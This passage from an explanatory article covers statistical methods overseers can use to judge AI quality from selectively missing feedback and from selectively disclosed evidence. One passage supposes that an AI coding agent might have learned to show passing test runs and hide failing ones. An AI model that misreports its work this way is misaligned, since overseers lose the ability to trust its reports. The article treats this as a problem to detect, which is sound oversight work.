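For each topic, the overseer has two statistics beyond the number of conversations: how many ratings arrived and how many were positive. But there are three unknowns, $q$, $r_+$ and $r_-$. More topics don't close the gap, since 18 topics provide 36 statistics and have 54 unknowns. The models that Morandi and Viswanathan compared deal with this in different ways:

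- The *basic* model assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users in a topic have the same response rate.
- The *shared-rates* model lets the two rates differ but assumes they are the same in every topic.
- The *weak-prior* model lets both rates vary by topic and says little about their likely values.
- The *informed* model also lets them vary, but starts from the belief that $r_+$ is around 7% and κ around 2.5.

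| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive score | 26.2% | |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
| Basic model | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Shared-rates model | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Weak-prior model | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Informed model | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |
| *True quality* | *62.5%* | |

Only the informed model's interval includes the true value. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates, and the informed model's interval included the true value in all 50 runs, while the basic model's interval included it in none.

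The failures are the most useful part of this experiment. The basic and shared-rates models each add an assumption to make the problem solvable, and both give narrow intervals far from the truth. Using a weak prior didn't help either. The weak-prior model used the same prior for the average response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, which presumably pulled κ towards 1.

The overseer wouldn't have noticed the error by checking how well the model fit the visible ratings. The basic and informed models did almost equally well on a standard test of predicting ratings left out of the fitting, although the basic model missed the true quality by 26 points and the informed model by 8.

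The informed model's success is weaker evidence, because its starting estimates were close to the simulator's settings. Satisfied users' response rates were spread evenly between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%, the same as the model's starting estimate. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated this figure for the simulator. The median κ was about 3.2, not far from the model's 2.5.

They also tried other ranges for κ. When κ was always 1, the informed model was off by 12.5 points and the naive score by only 2.5. When κ could reach 30, the informed model was off by 12.9 points and the naive score by 43. The informed model did much better than the naive score in this second test, but the median κ was still only about 5.5. A test with most topics near 15 would have been harder.

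The 50 successful runs all used the same answers, so true quality was 62.5% every time. The intervals were typically 40 points wide, and the model's central estimate was too low in 45 runs. These runs don't show how accurate the model's estimates would be for a product with a true quality of 30% or 90%.

An overseer with a real product also has to get κ from somewhere. Morandi and Viswanathan's summary says that an operator can read the necessary facts off any feedback channel. But a dashboard shows the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, which by the κ rule is

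$$\frac{D}{U}=\kappa\times\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

This ratio depends on quality as well as on κ. The paper acknowledges the problem later and suggests assuming at this step that quality is about 50%, so that κ is $D/U$. Putting that value back into the rule gives odds of $U/D\times D/U=1$, so the central estimate for a single topic is about 50% whatever ratings came in.

They defend the shortcut by trying other values. If a dashboard shows two thumbs down for each thumbs up, and quality is between 30% and 70%, then κ is between 0.9 and 4.7. They say this fits comfortably within one standard deviation of the model's prior for κ, but by their own figures one standard deviation covers only 1.4 to 4.6. They also say 30% to 70% is a wider range than is reasonable for any commercial product. Yet the deployment they cite for its naive score of 34% had an estimated quality of 83%, which requires a κ of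 about 9.5. The deployment's figures come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), an earlier description of the method.

The estimate from the 10,000 conversations depends heavily on the overseer's starting beliefs. If the overseer treats the conversations as a single topic, considers every level of quality equally likely and uses the informed model's default priors, it estimates quality at about 54%, with an interval of roughly 30% to 78%. If true quality is 80%, the interval misses it. The default prior puts the response rate among satisfied users at about 7%, but in this case only 2% responded.

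Morandi and Viswanathan advise operators to vary the priors and check how much the answer changes, warning that a large change means the data contain too little information. They also recommend setting the priors once and keeping them fixed. An overseer can then track changes in quality over time, provided users' habits stay the same. To learn the level of quality, the overseer needs to measure κ, for example by auditing a random sample of the silent conversations.

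### Learning from copies and clicks

Developers can also learn from *implicit feedback*, meaning things users do for their own reasons, such as copying an answer. This gives them far more data than the thumbs buttons, but it has no equivalent of a thumbs down. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a way to train a reward model on such data, called ImplicitRM. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also disposed to act. This divides the answers into four groups:

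| Group | User likes the answer | User is disposed to act | Copy recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative-active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive-passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative-passive | No | No | No |

A copied answer must be positive-active, but an uncopied one could belong to any of the other three groups. ImplicitRM therefore trains one small neural network to estimate the chance $p$ that the user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance $t$ that the user is disposed to act. The method treats liking an answer and being disposed to act as independent given the prompt and answer.

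Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and $t$ is 0.3 for some answer. The user then copies it with probability 0.18. If there is no copy, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

$$w=\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}=\frac{0.6\times 0.7}{0.82}=0.51.$$

Training counts this answer as 51% liked and 49% disliked. For a copied answer, $w$ is 1. The training objective for $p$ is to make the average of

$$-\,w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$$

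as small as possible, and there is a matching objective for $t$. The procedure alternates between calculating the group probabilities from the current networks and updating the networks to fit them.

Wang and colleagues prove that the objective for $p$ is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one a developer would use if every user's opinion were visible. The theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. To satisfy this assumption, the developer must already know how likely users are to have liked the answers they didn't copy, which is the original problem.

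The copies alone can't supply this knowledge, because they reveal only the product $p\times t$. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes the same problem in medical records, where a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or not yet diagnosed. Swapping the model of who has the condition with the model of who gets diagnosed doesn't change the fit to the data. In the example above, setting $p$ to 0.3 and $t$ to 0.6 would predict the same 18% copy rate, but the probability that an uncopied answer was liked would be 15% instead of 51%.

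This caused a complete failure in one of Weng and Engelhard's simulations. They generated 4,000 patients with four characteristics. Two affected whether a patient had the condition, and the other two affected when it was diagnosed. A method that used all four characteristics to model both the condition and the timing of diagnosis couldn't separate the two effects. When the researchers specified which characteristics affected diagnosis, the same method did nearly as well as a model trained on every patient's true condition.

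ImplicitRM has no such help, because it gives both networks the same input, a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. It still performed well in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used three public datasets with known ratings and measured how much of the variation in those ratings each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Treating uncopied answers as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
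|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

They then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to refuse harmful requests, and tested it on HarmBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers. An AI judge rated 93% of the model's responses safe after training with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best competing method, and 84% with a reward model that had treated uncopied answers as disliked.

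But the copies in these experiments were simulated, and the simulation avoided the hardest part of the problem. Wang and colleagues motivate their method by noting that users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Their simulation, however, hid positive feedback at random, so every liked answer in a dataset was equally likely to have a visible copy. The results show that ImplicitRM copes well with liked answers that nobody copied, but not that it can distinguish an unpopular kind of answer from one that people like but seldom copy. Liu and colleagues used real chat logs and had mixed results with another kind of implicit feedback, users' follow-up messages.

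Researchers have found several kinds of extra information that would separate $p$ from $t$. For example, a developer may know of something that affects whether people copy an answer without affecting whether they like it, such as a redesign that made the copy button easier to find. This corresponds to specifying for Weng and Engelhard's method which characteristics affect diagnosis.

*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) instead assumes that both chances follow logistic curves, the S-shaped curves used in the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the coefficients in the curve for $p$ are larger in total than those in the curve for $t$, so the two curves can't be swapped. Both chances are then identifiable, but only because of the curves' assumed shape, which a developer would find hard to justify for real users.

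A more practical option is to find some answers that users almost certainly liked. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) shows that this is enough if such cases exist for every combination of the features that affect the chance of a label. Suppose users copy 18% of all answers in some topic, but 30% of the answers for which they thanked the model. If those users liked the answers and were as likely to copy as other users who liked theirs, then $t$ is 30%, and users liked $0.18/0.30=60\%$ of the answers. If users who say thanks are more likely to copy than others who liked their answers, $t$ is lower than 30%, and the true share is higher than 60%.

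## Bound the conclusion when the filter cannot be estimated

Suppose the developer with 10,000 conversations cannot estimate κ, because there is no evidence of what silent users thought and nobody has measured κ for a similar product. The developer can still conclude from the counts that between 1.6% and 98% of users were satisfied. The low figure assumes that only the 160 users who gave a thumbs up were satisfied, and the high figure assumes that all 9,640 silent users were too.

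These limits are often called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, derive them by splitting the population into people who respond and people who don't. With $Y=1$ for a satisfied user and $R=1$ for one who left a rating,

$$P(Y=1)=P(Y=1\mid R=1)\,P(R=1)+P(Y=1\mid R=0)\,P(R=0).$$

For the chatbot, the share of all users who were satisfied is $0.444\times 0.036+s\times 0.964$, where $s$ is the share of silent users who were satisfied. The developer knows every number except $s$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The range of possible results is therefore always as wide as the share of users who stayed silent, here 96.4 percentage points. Collecting more conversations at the same response rate would not narrow it.

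The range is also *sharp*, meaning that any other valid range based on the same data must contain it (*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, 2026).

Dominitz and Manski apply this to a New York Times/Siena College election poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded, about 1.4%. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to report a *total margin of error* instead, which is

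$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{N}+(1-r)^2}$$

when nothing is known about the people who didn't respond. Here $r$ is the response rate and $N$ the number of responses. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as responses come in, and the second is the possible bias from silence, which doesn't. For this poll the formula gives about 49 points.

They recommend that a pollster in this position report the midpoint of the range, because it has the smallest possible worst-case error. For the chatbot, the midpoint is 49.8%, which can be wrong by at most 48.2 points, while the naive score of 44.4% can be wrong by up to 53.6. But the midpoint would be a poor number for a dashboard, because with 360 ratings in 10,000 conversations it would lie between 48.2% and 51.8% however those users rated the chatbot.

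### Add assumptions one at a time

Few decisions can be made with a range of 1.6% to 98%. The range is mainly useful as a starting point, because it shows how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions.

| What the developer assumes | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Only that ratings are honest | 1.6% to 98% |
| Neither group has a response rate above 20% | 8% to 90% |
| Dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate (κ ≥ 1) | 44% to 98% |
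| κ is between 1 and 6 | 44% to 83% |
| κ is exactly 1 | 44% |

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues for showing this trade-off openly. People with different views can agree on a conclusion that needs only weak assumptions but may dispute one that needs strong ones. He thinks the rewards for definite findings tempt researchers to assume more than they can defend, a temptation he calls "the lure of incredible certitude". One result is "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. If one team assumes that κ is 1 and reports 44%, while another assumes that κ is 5 and reports 80%, they may argue without noticing that they agree about the data.

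Manski knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, which weakens any defense of κ = 1 as the simplest explanation of the counts. The preference for simplicity looks especially weak here, since clicking takes effort and annoyed users have a different reason to make that effort.

### Report the conclusion as a function of κ

By the κ rule, the odds that a user was satisfied are 0.8κ, so the share satisfied is

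$$q(\kappa)=\frac{0.8\,\kappa}{1+0.8\,\kappa}.$$

A developer who can't pin κ down can report this whole curve, together with the value of κ at which a decision would change. If the developer will release the model only when at least a share $t$ of users is satisfied, that value is

$$\kappa^*=\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{D}{U},$$

where $D/U$ is the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, here 1.25.

| Share needed for release | κ at which the decision flips | Decision if κ is between 1 and 6 |
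|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | Release |
| 60% | 1.9 | Depends on κ |
| 70% | 2.9 | Depends on κ |
| 80% | 5.0 | Depends on κ |
| 90% | 11.3 | Hold back |

So a wide range can still settle a decision if the threshold lies outside it. If the threshold lies inside the range, the developer can use the flip point to investigate a more specific question. With a threshold of 70%, the question is whether dissatisfied users are about three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, because at the flip point 6.7% of dissatisfied users and 2.3% of satisfied users leave a rating. People who know the product may have a view on whether those rates are plausible, even if they have no idea what share of users is satisfied.

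The table leaves out chance variation in the 360 ratings. Including it with 95% intervals puts the flip point for a 70% threshold between 2.4 and 3.6, and widens the range for κ between 1 and 6 from 44–83% to about 39–86%. Most of the uncertainty still comes from κ.

Comparing two versions requires an assumption about how κ changed between them. The new version in the earlier example had 240 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down. If κ could be anything from 1 to 6 for each version separately, the share satisfied is 44% to 83% for the old version and 62% to 91% for the new one. These ranges overlap, so the new version could be worse, but only if κ fell by more than half. Unless the developer moved a button or attracted a different kind of user, such a large drop seems unlikely, and the comparison is much safer than either version's estimate.

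### Consider every way of completing the record

An overseer may also have to judge a single case from an incomplete record. De Cooman and Zaffalon's *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations* begins with a disease that 1% of people have and a test that detects it perfectly. If a patient's test result is missing, naive conditioning leaves the chance of disease at 1%. But if the clinic loses only negative results, the patient is certainly healthy, and if it loses only positive ones, the patient is certainly ill. The clinic might also lose both kinds in any proportion, so if we don't know how results go missing, the chance of disease could be anything from 0 to 1.

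Their *conservative updating rule* generalises this. Let $e$ be the facts on record, $r$ the missing ones and $c$ the conclusion. The overseer works out the probability of $c$ for every possible value of $r$ and reports the lowest and the highest:

$$\min_r P(c\mid e,r)\ \le\ P(c\mid \text{record})\ \le\ \max_r P(c\mid e,r).$$

The rule doesn't require a model of the filter, but it assumes that once all the facts are known, which of them had been missing makes no further difference.

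A shorter paper, *Updating with incomplete observations* (2003), applies the rule to a standard artificial example of medical diagnosis. A smoker has an abnormal X-ray, and the record contains nothing else. Ordinary updating puts the chance of lung cancer at about 65%. The conservative rule allows for any values of the missing entries. The chance of cancer could be as low as 10% if the patient has tuberculosis, which would explain the X-ray, but it rises to about 94% if the patient is breathless and has neither tuberculosis nor bronchitis. The rule therefore gives no diagnosis. If the record also showed tuberculosis, the rule would reject cancer as the diagnosis.

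The width of the range depends on what the filter was allowed to do. In the earlier example, an auditor knows that exactly one of three models is safe and has to name an unsafe rival to the team's favourite, model 1. The auditor names model 3. If we don't know how the auditor chooses when both rivals are unsafe, the chance that model 2 is the safe one lies between 1/2 and 1. If the auditor was also free to say nothing, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. It would be 0 if the auditor stayed silent whenever model 2 was safe, because the auditor would then name model 3 only when model 1 was safe. De Cooman and Zaffalon show the same thing for a Monty Hall host who may decline to open a door. So an overseer who can't learn how an auditor chooses can still narrow the range by requiring an answer.

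### Use what is known about part of the filter

The conservative updating rule treats the whole filter as unknown, even when the overseer knows a lot about it. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2009) divides the filter into two parts. The overseer updates as usual where information went missing through a process known to satisfy CAR, and considers every possibility only for the rest of the missing information.

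In their main example, a senior doctor reads a junior colleague's notes about a breathless patient with no sign of bronchitis. The colleague established that the patient either smokes or has recently been to Asia, but not both, and never found out which. The senior doctor suspects that the patient was hiding something for unknown reasons, so this gap belongs to the unknown part of the filter. The notes also lack an X-ray result, only because the colleague ordered no tests. The result would have been missing whatever an X-ray might have shown, so this gap satisfies CAR.

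| Treatment of the missing answer | Lung cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visited Asia and doesn't smoke | 5.2% | 25.8% |
| Patient smokes and hasn't visited Asia | 42.3% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary updating, assuming CAR | 41.8% | 4.5% |

The two possible answers lead to different diagnoses, so under the rule the doctor should find out more. The patient turns out to have visited Asia, and after an abnormal X-ray the chance of tuberculosis is 75%. A doctor who had assumed CAR might not have asked about Asia. After the same X-ray, that doctor would have put the chance of cancer at 86% and made the wrong diagnosis.

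Ordinary updating gives figures so close to the smoker's because, in this example, smokers who haven't been to Asia are 99 times as common as non-smokers who have. Zaffalon and Miranda made their patient one of those rare non-smokers, so the example shows how bad the mistake can be, but not how often it would happen. Asking one more question also takes very little time, and the choice would be harder if the missing fact took a week of expert time to find.

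Splitting the filter helps with feedback too. Suppose the developer had shown the rating buttons in only 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations, chosen at random, and received the same 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. The developer can set aside the other 9,000 conversations because the buttons were withheld at random. That leaves only 640 users who saw the buttons and ignored them, so the worst-case range for satisfaction shrinks from 1.6–98% to 16–80%.

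*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) uses this idea to estimate how common HIV is in Malawi. Some people's test results were missing because of careless data collection, which the paper treats as unrelated to whether they had HIV. It assumes the same about people who had moved away during the survey, which is harder to accept because they may differ from others in their risk. The gain from splitting the filter therefore depends on classifying each gap correctly.

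Zaffalon and Miranda also warn against assuming that a filter behaves the same way every time, as a die does. People who decide what to reveal are communicating, and they may change what they choose to say. A developer who measured κ last spring should therefore use a range around the old value.

### Treat the filter as an opponent

Sometimes an overseer needs a single probability rather than a range, perhaps because another program takes it as input. Van Ommen and colleagues look for the answer that does best against the worst possible filter. In the die example, where the speaker says either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", the probability of a 3 after the first statement can be anything from 0 to 1/3, depending on how the speaker chooses when both statements are true. Their answer after that statement is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

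Van Ommen and colleagues derive this from an imaginary game. The speaker sees the result and picks a true statement, and the listener replies with a probability for each result. The listener receives a penalty, such as the *logarithmic loss* $-\ln Q$, where $Q$ is the probability the listener gave to the actual result. The speaker tries to maximize the average penalty, and the listener tries to minimize it.

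If the listener gives a 3 a lower probability after the first statement than after the second, a hostile speaker who rolls a 3 will always make the first statement. The listener can prevent this by giving a 3 the same probability after both. On a fair die that probability has to be 1/6, because a 3 comes up one time in six. A 4 must also get 1/6, which leaves 2/3 to share between the other two results.

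Van Ommen and colleagues call this condition *reverse coarsening at random*, or RCAR, because it swaps the roles of cases and reports:

$$\text{CAR: } P(\text{told } U\mid w)=P(\text{told } U\mid w') \qquad \text{RCAR: } P(w\mid \text{told } U)=P(w\mid \text{told } U')$$

Under RCAR, a case is equally likely after every report it is consistent with. (The full definition adds a condition for reports that the worst filter never sends.) An overseer can use RCAR without assuming anything about the real filter, because RCAR describes the worst filter, whereas CAR is a claim about the real one and may be false.

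The safe answer costs surprisingly little in the die example. The table gives the average logarithmic loss over many rolls.

| What the speaker does after a 3 or a 4 | Naive conditioning | Safe answer | Listener who knows the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Always makes the first statement | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.16 |

The figures for naive conditioning and the safe answer don't depend on how the speaker chooses, so the safe answer always does better on average. A listener who knows the filter can do better still, unless the speaker chooses by tossing a coin.

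### When the safe answer depends on the penalty

For logarithmic loss, RCAR always identifies the worst filter, but the answer can change with another loss function. Suppose an AI agent's task failed for one of four reasons, A, B, C or D. A and B each have a probability of 1/3, and C and D each have 1/6. An automatic summary reads either "A or B" or "B, C or D". Under logarithmic loss, the safe probability for B is 1/3 after either summary.

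*Brier loss* adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities, including those given to results that didn't happen. If B is the true reason and the overseer gave it 1/3, the loss depends on how the other 2/3 was divided. After "A or B", A got all of it, and the loss is $(2/3)^2+(2/3)^2=0.89$. After "B, C or D", C and D got 1/3 each, and the loss is only $(2/3)^2+(1/3)^2+(1/3)^2=0.67$. A hostile filter would therefore always report a B failure as "A or B". To guard against this, the overseer should raise B to about 38% after "A or B" and lower it to about 28% after "B, C or D", which makes the two losses equal at 0.77.

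For some channels, the choice of penalty doesn't change the worst filter. Van Ommen and colleagues prove this for a wide class of symmetric penalties if every report leaves at most two possibilities, or if every report rules out exactly one, as when an auditor names one failing model. It also holds for other channels whose reports form a *matroid*, a structure in which one can swap a possibility in one report for a possibility from another and get a third valid report. For any other channel, once redundant reports are removed and unrelated parts are separated, logarithmic and Brier loss give different worst filters for some prior. They can still agree for other priors, as they do on the fair die because the two statements are mirror images.

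An overseer using one of these channels can compute the safe probability without knowing who will use that probability or for what. With other channels, the overseer should first ask how errors will be penalised.

### Are these methods too pessimistic?

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953, then abandoned them because the results were often so conservative. Election polling seems to support that decision, since polls with very low response rates usually miss the result by a few points, far less than the 49 points that the total margin of error allows.

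But pollsters can check their estimates against the result after every election and correct their methods. A developer never finds out how many of the users who gave no feedback were satisfied, so it has no similar record of accuracy to justify its confidence.

De Cooman and Zaffalon reply that an indefinite answer follows from not knowing the filter. Anyone who learns more about the filter will get a narrower answer within the original range, so they never have to retract the conservative answer. Van Ommen and colleagues accept that few filters are as unhelpful as possible, but they defend the worst case because it limits the expected loss whatever the filter does. They also point out that their answers match those of a Bayesian with a particular prior over filters. In the Monty Hall puzzle, that prior corresponds to the host choosing at random, which many people would have assumed anyway.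 They leave open how much worse this caution generally makes the answers when the filter isn't hostile.

The complaint is fair about bounds that use no assumptions. No developer seriously thinks that all 9,640 silent users were unhappy, and ignoring what one knows is also a mistake. Zaffalon and Miranda themselves make this criticism of the conservative updating rule. But the complaint justifies only adding assumptions the developer can defend, such as a range for κ, and not picking a single value.

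An overseer who has only a range can still make a decision. Manski's paper describes how to combine a range with a rule for choosing under uncertainty. One such rule, *minimax regret*, picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose releasing the model gains one unit for each percentage point of satisfaction above 70% and loses one for each point below. If satisfaction lies between 44% and 83%, releasing could lose up to 26 units, while holding back could forgo up to 13, so an overseer following the rule would hold back. If the range were 60% to 90%, the overseer would release the model, though that might still be the wrong choice.

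### Learn a reward that could be wrong in many ways

Developers who train models on feedback face the same problem, but they have to estimate a whole reward function instead of one percentage. Many reward functions may fit the same comparisons. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these functions the *feasible set* and say that most existing methods pick an arbitrary one and treat it as the true reward.

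They propose choosing the option that does best under the least favourable reward in the set:

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. Suppose the raters who dislike flattery dropped out before comparing any flattering answers with candid ones. The developer knows only that flattery is worth between 3 points less and 1 point more than candour. If it has to train for one style, candour is the robust choice because its largest possible loss is 1 point, compared with 3 for flattery.

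Lazzati and Metelli define the *uninformativeness* of the feedback as the worst-case loss that remains even with the best choice. If this loss is too high for the purpose, the developer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. A method that picks an arbitrary reward does not show the developer when the loss is too high.

They illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road that has balls, squares and triangles placed along it. Alice values the balls at 0.7, the squares at 0.1 and the triangles at 0.2, but the algorithm isn't given these values. It has to estimate, from one demonstration and five comparisons, how much Alice prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. The rewards that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, and the algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82.

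An arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by 1.64, but only if it lay at one end of the range and the truth at the other. The range also includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which driver Alice prefers. The algorithm can only estimate how much better one way of behaving is than another, and this demonstration used a reward function with three unknown values, far fewer than a language model's has.

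The approach has an advantage when a filter has removed some of the feedback, because each true comparison eliminates only rewards that contradict it. Withholding comparisons can leave the feasible set larger, but the set still contains the true reward, so the worst-case guarantee holds. This depends on every comparison being correct. A careful rater who picks answer A three times out of four picks B the rest of the time, and if the filter passes on only the B choices, they could eliminate the true reward.

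## When whoever selects the feedback wants a particular conclusion

Worst-case updating often gives wide ranges because it has to allow for any possible filter. But overseers often know what the people selecting the feedback want. A developer that reports its own test results wants the model to look good. Similarly, an AI coding agent that was rewarded in training whenever users approved its work may have learned to show the test runs that passed and leave out the ones that failed, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. An overseer who knows what such a *reporter* is aiming for can work out what it would have shown in each case, and can learn from what it left out.

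### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's Read the Sequences essay on filtered evidence describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. With enough signs to choose from, he could make a listener who simply updates on each statement believe almost anything.

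Suppose each of ten signs appears on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty boxes, independently of the others, and a box is equally likely to have a diamond or be empty. A sign that is present multiplies the odds of a diamond by 1.5, and a sign that is absent divides them by 1.5. The arguer names five signs and stops. He would have named any other sign he could, so the remaining five must be absent. They cancel the first five exactly, and the probability of a diamond is still 50%. A listener who counts only the five named signs would get odds of $1.5^5$, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

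If he names seven signs, the odds are $1.5^{7-3}$, or about 5 to 1 in favour of a diamond. If he names only three, they are about 5 to 1 against. Those three true statements in favour of a diamond make it less likely, because a box with a diamond would usually have more signs for him to name.

This changes if he has time to mention only three signs. He can find three on 99% of boxes with diamonds, but also on 83% of empty ones. Hearing three signs therefore raises the probability of a diamond only to 54%, while a listener who forgets that he chose them would put it at 77%. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *concealment*, which is leaving out bad evidence when there is room for it, from *selection*, which is filling limited room with the best evidence from a larger pool.

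Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. A listener who has already checked the other nine signs learns nothing from the arguer's silence about them, and should give the blue stamp its full weight.

### How silence unravels

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that someone with information to report may gain nothing by withholding it. Suppose a developer has measured its model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value was equally likely beforehand. The developer can publish the exact figure or say nothing, and it wants the overseer's estimate of quality to be as high as possible.

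1. Suppose the overseer reads silence as average quality, 0.5. Every developer with a figure above 0.5 then does better by publishing it.
2. Only developers below 0.5 now stay silent, and their average is 0.25. An overseer who realises this will read silence as 0.25.
3. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by publishing too, which leaves a silent group with an average of 0.125.
4. The same thing happens at every later step. If the overseer reads silence as any positive number $s$, only developers below $s$ stay silent, and their average is $s/2$.

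The only consistent assumption about an unpublished figure is that it is 0. Every developer with a figure above 0 then publishes it, so the overseer learns all the figures without forcing anyone to reveal them. Economists call this *unravelling*.

The argument holds only if the overseer can verify the reports. If developers could invent figures, a developer whose true figure was 0.2 would claim 0.9, and published figures would mean little.

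The overseer must also know what the reporter wants. Suppose half of all reporters want a high estimate and the other half want a low one. If the overseer treats every unreported figure as 0.5, reporters who want a high estimate hide figures below 0.5, and those who want a low estimate hide figures above it. The hidden figures then average 0.5, so the overseer's assumption is correct and no reporter has a reason to reveal more, even though half of all the figures stay hidden.

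Finally, the overseer must know that the reporter has the evidence. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, calls this assumption crucial. It often fails for AI, because an outsider may not know which tests a developer has run.

### When the reporter may have nothing to report

Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose the developer has a result with probability $p$. A developer without a result can't prove that it has none, so a developer with a poor result can withhold it and look like one that never ran the test.

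Let $t$ be the quality that the overseer infers from silence. A developer with a result above $t$ publishes it, and one with a result below $t$ keeps quiet. The silent group therefore contains two kinds of developer. A share $1-p$ of all developers have no result, and their average quality is 1/2. A share $pt$ have a result below $t$, and their average is $t/2$. For the overseer's reading to be correct, $t$ must equal the average of the whole silent group:

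$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12+pt\cdot\tfrac t2}{(1-p)+pt}.$$

Multiplying out gives $pt^2+2(1-p)t-(1-p)=0$, and the positive solution is

$$t=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

If the developer has a result half the time ($p = 0.5$), $\sqrt{1-p}$ is 0.707 and $t$ is $0.707/1.707$, or 0.41. If it has one 90% of the time ($p = 0.9$), $\sqrt{1-p}$ is 0.316 and $t$ is 0.24. The share of silent developers that are hiding something is $1-\sqrt{1-p}$.

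| Chance that the developer has a result | How to read silence | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

An overseer can mostly ignore a missing result from an expensive test that few developers run, but when the test is standard and takes only an afternoon, a missing result is evidence that the outcome was unfavorable.

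Trusting overseers also cause more silence. Suppose $p$ is 90% but the overseer assumes that silent developers have an average quality of 0.5. Developers will then hide every result below 0.5, so 45% of all developers will hide one, compared with 22% if the overseer judges silence correctly. The average quality of silent developers is then about 0.30, so the overseer overrates them by about 0.20.

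Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, extends the link between expected evidence and scepticism well beyond this example. He defines what it means for one overseer to expect a reporter to hold more evidence than another overseer expects, and shows that the first overseer responds less favourably to every message exactly when this condition holds.

In Dye's model, developers that are more likely to have a result also publish a wider range of results, since $t$ falls as $p$ rises. That isn't true in every model. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) studies agents who pass evidence to their successors. As communication between them gets easier, they end up disclosing only the most favourable kind of signal.

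### Dropping data to look like a better model

A developer with thousands of test cases can do more than publish or hide a single figure. Gao studies a reporter who can't invent observations but can delete any of them. In one example, an algorithm predicts rain correctly 80% of the time if it is good and 60% if it is poor. Suppose the developer has the poor version and 900 test cases.

| Outcome | Share for a good version | Share for the poor version | Cases the developer has | Cases it shows |
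|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% | 360 | 360 |
| Predicted rain, it rained | 20% | 20% | 180 | 120 |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% | 270 | 60 |
| Predicted dry, it rained | 10% | 10% | 90 | 60 |
| Total | | | 900 | 600 |

The 600 cases look exactly like an honest record of a good version. The developer leaves in 120 mistakes because a record with none wouldn't match any real version and would reveal the deletion. It also deletes some correct predictions of rain to keep the proportions right. The published cases therefore contain no suspicious patterns for the overseer to find.

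But deleting cases makes the record smaller. To show $m$ cases that look good, the developer of a poor version needs $1.5m$ to start with. This factor is the largest ratio between the two versions' outcome shares:

$$r=\max_d \frac{f_{\text{good}}(d)}{f_{\text{poor}}(d)}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}=1.5,$$

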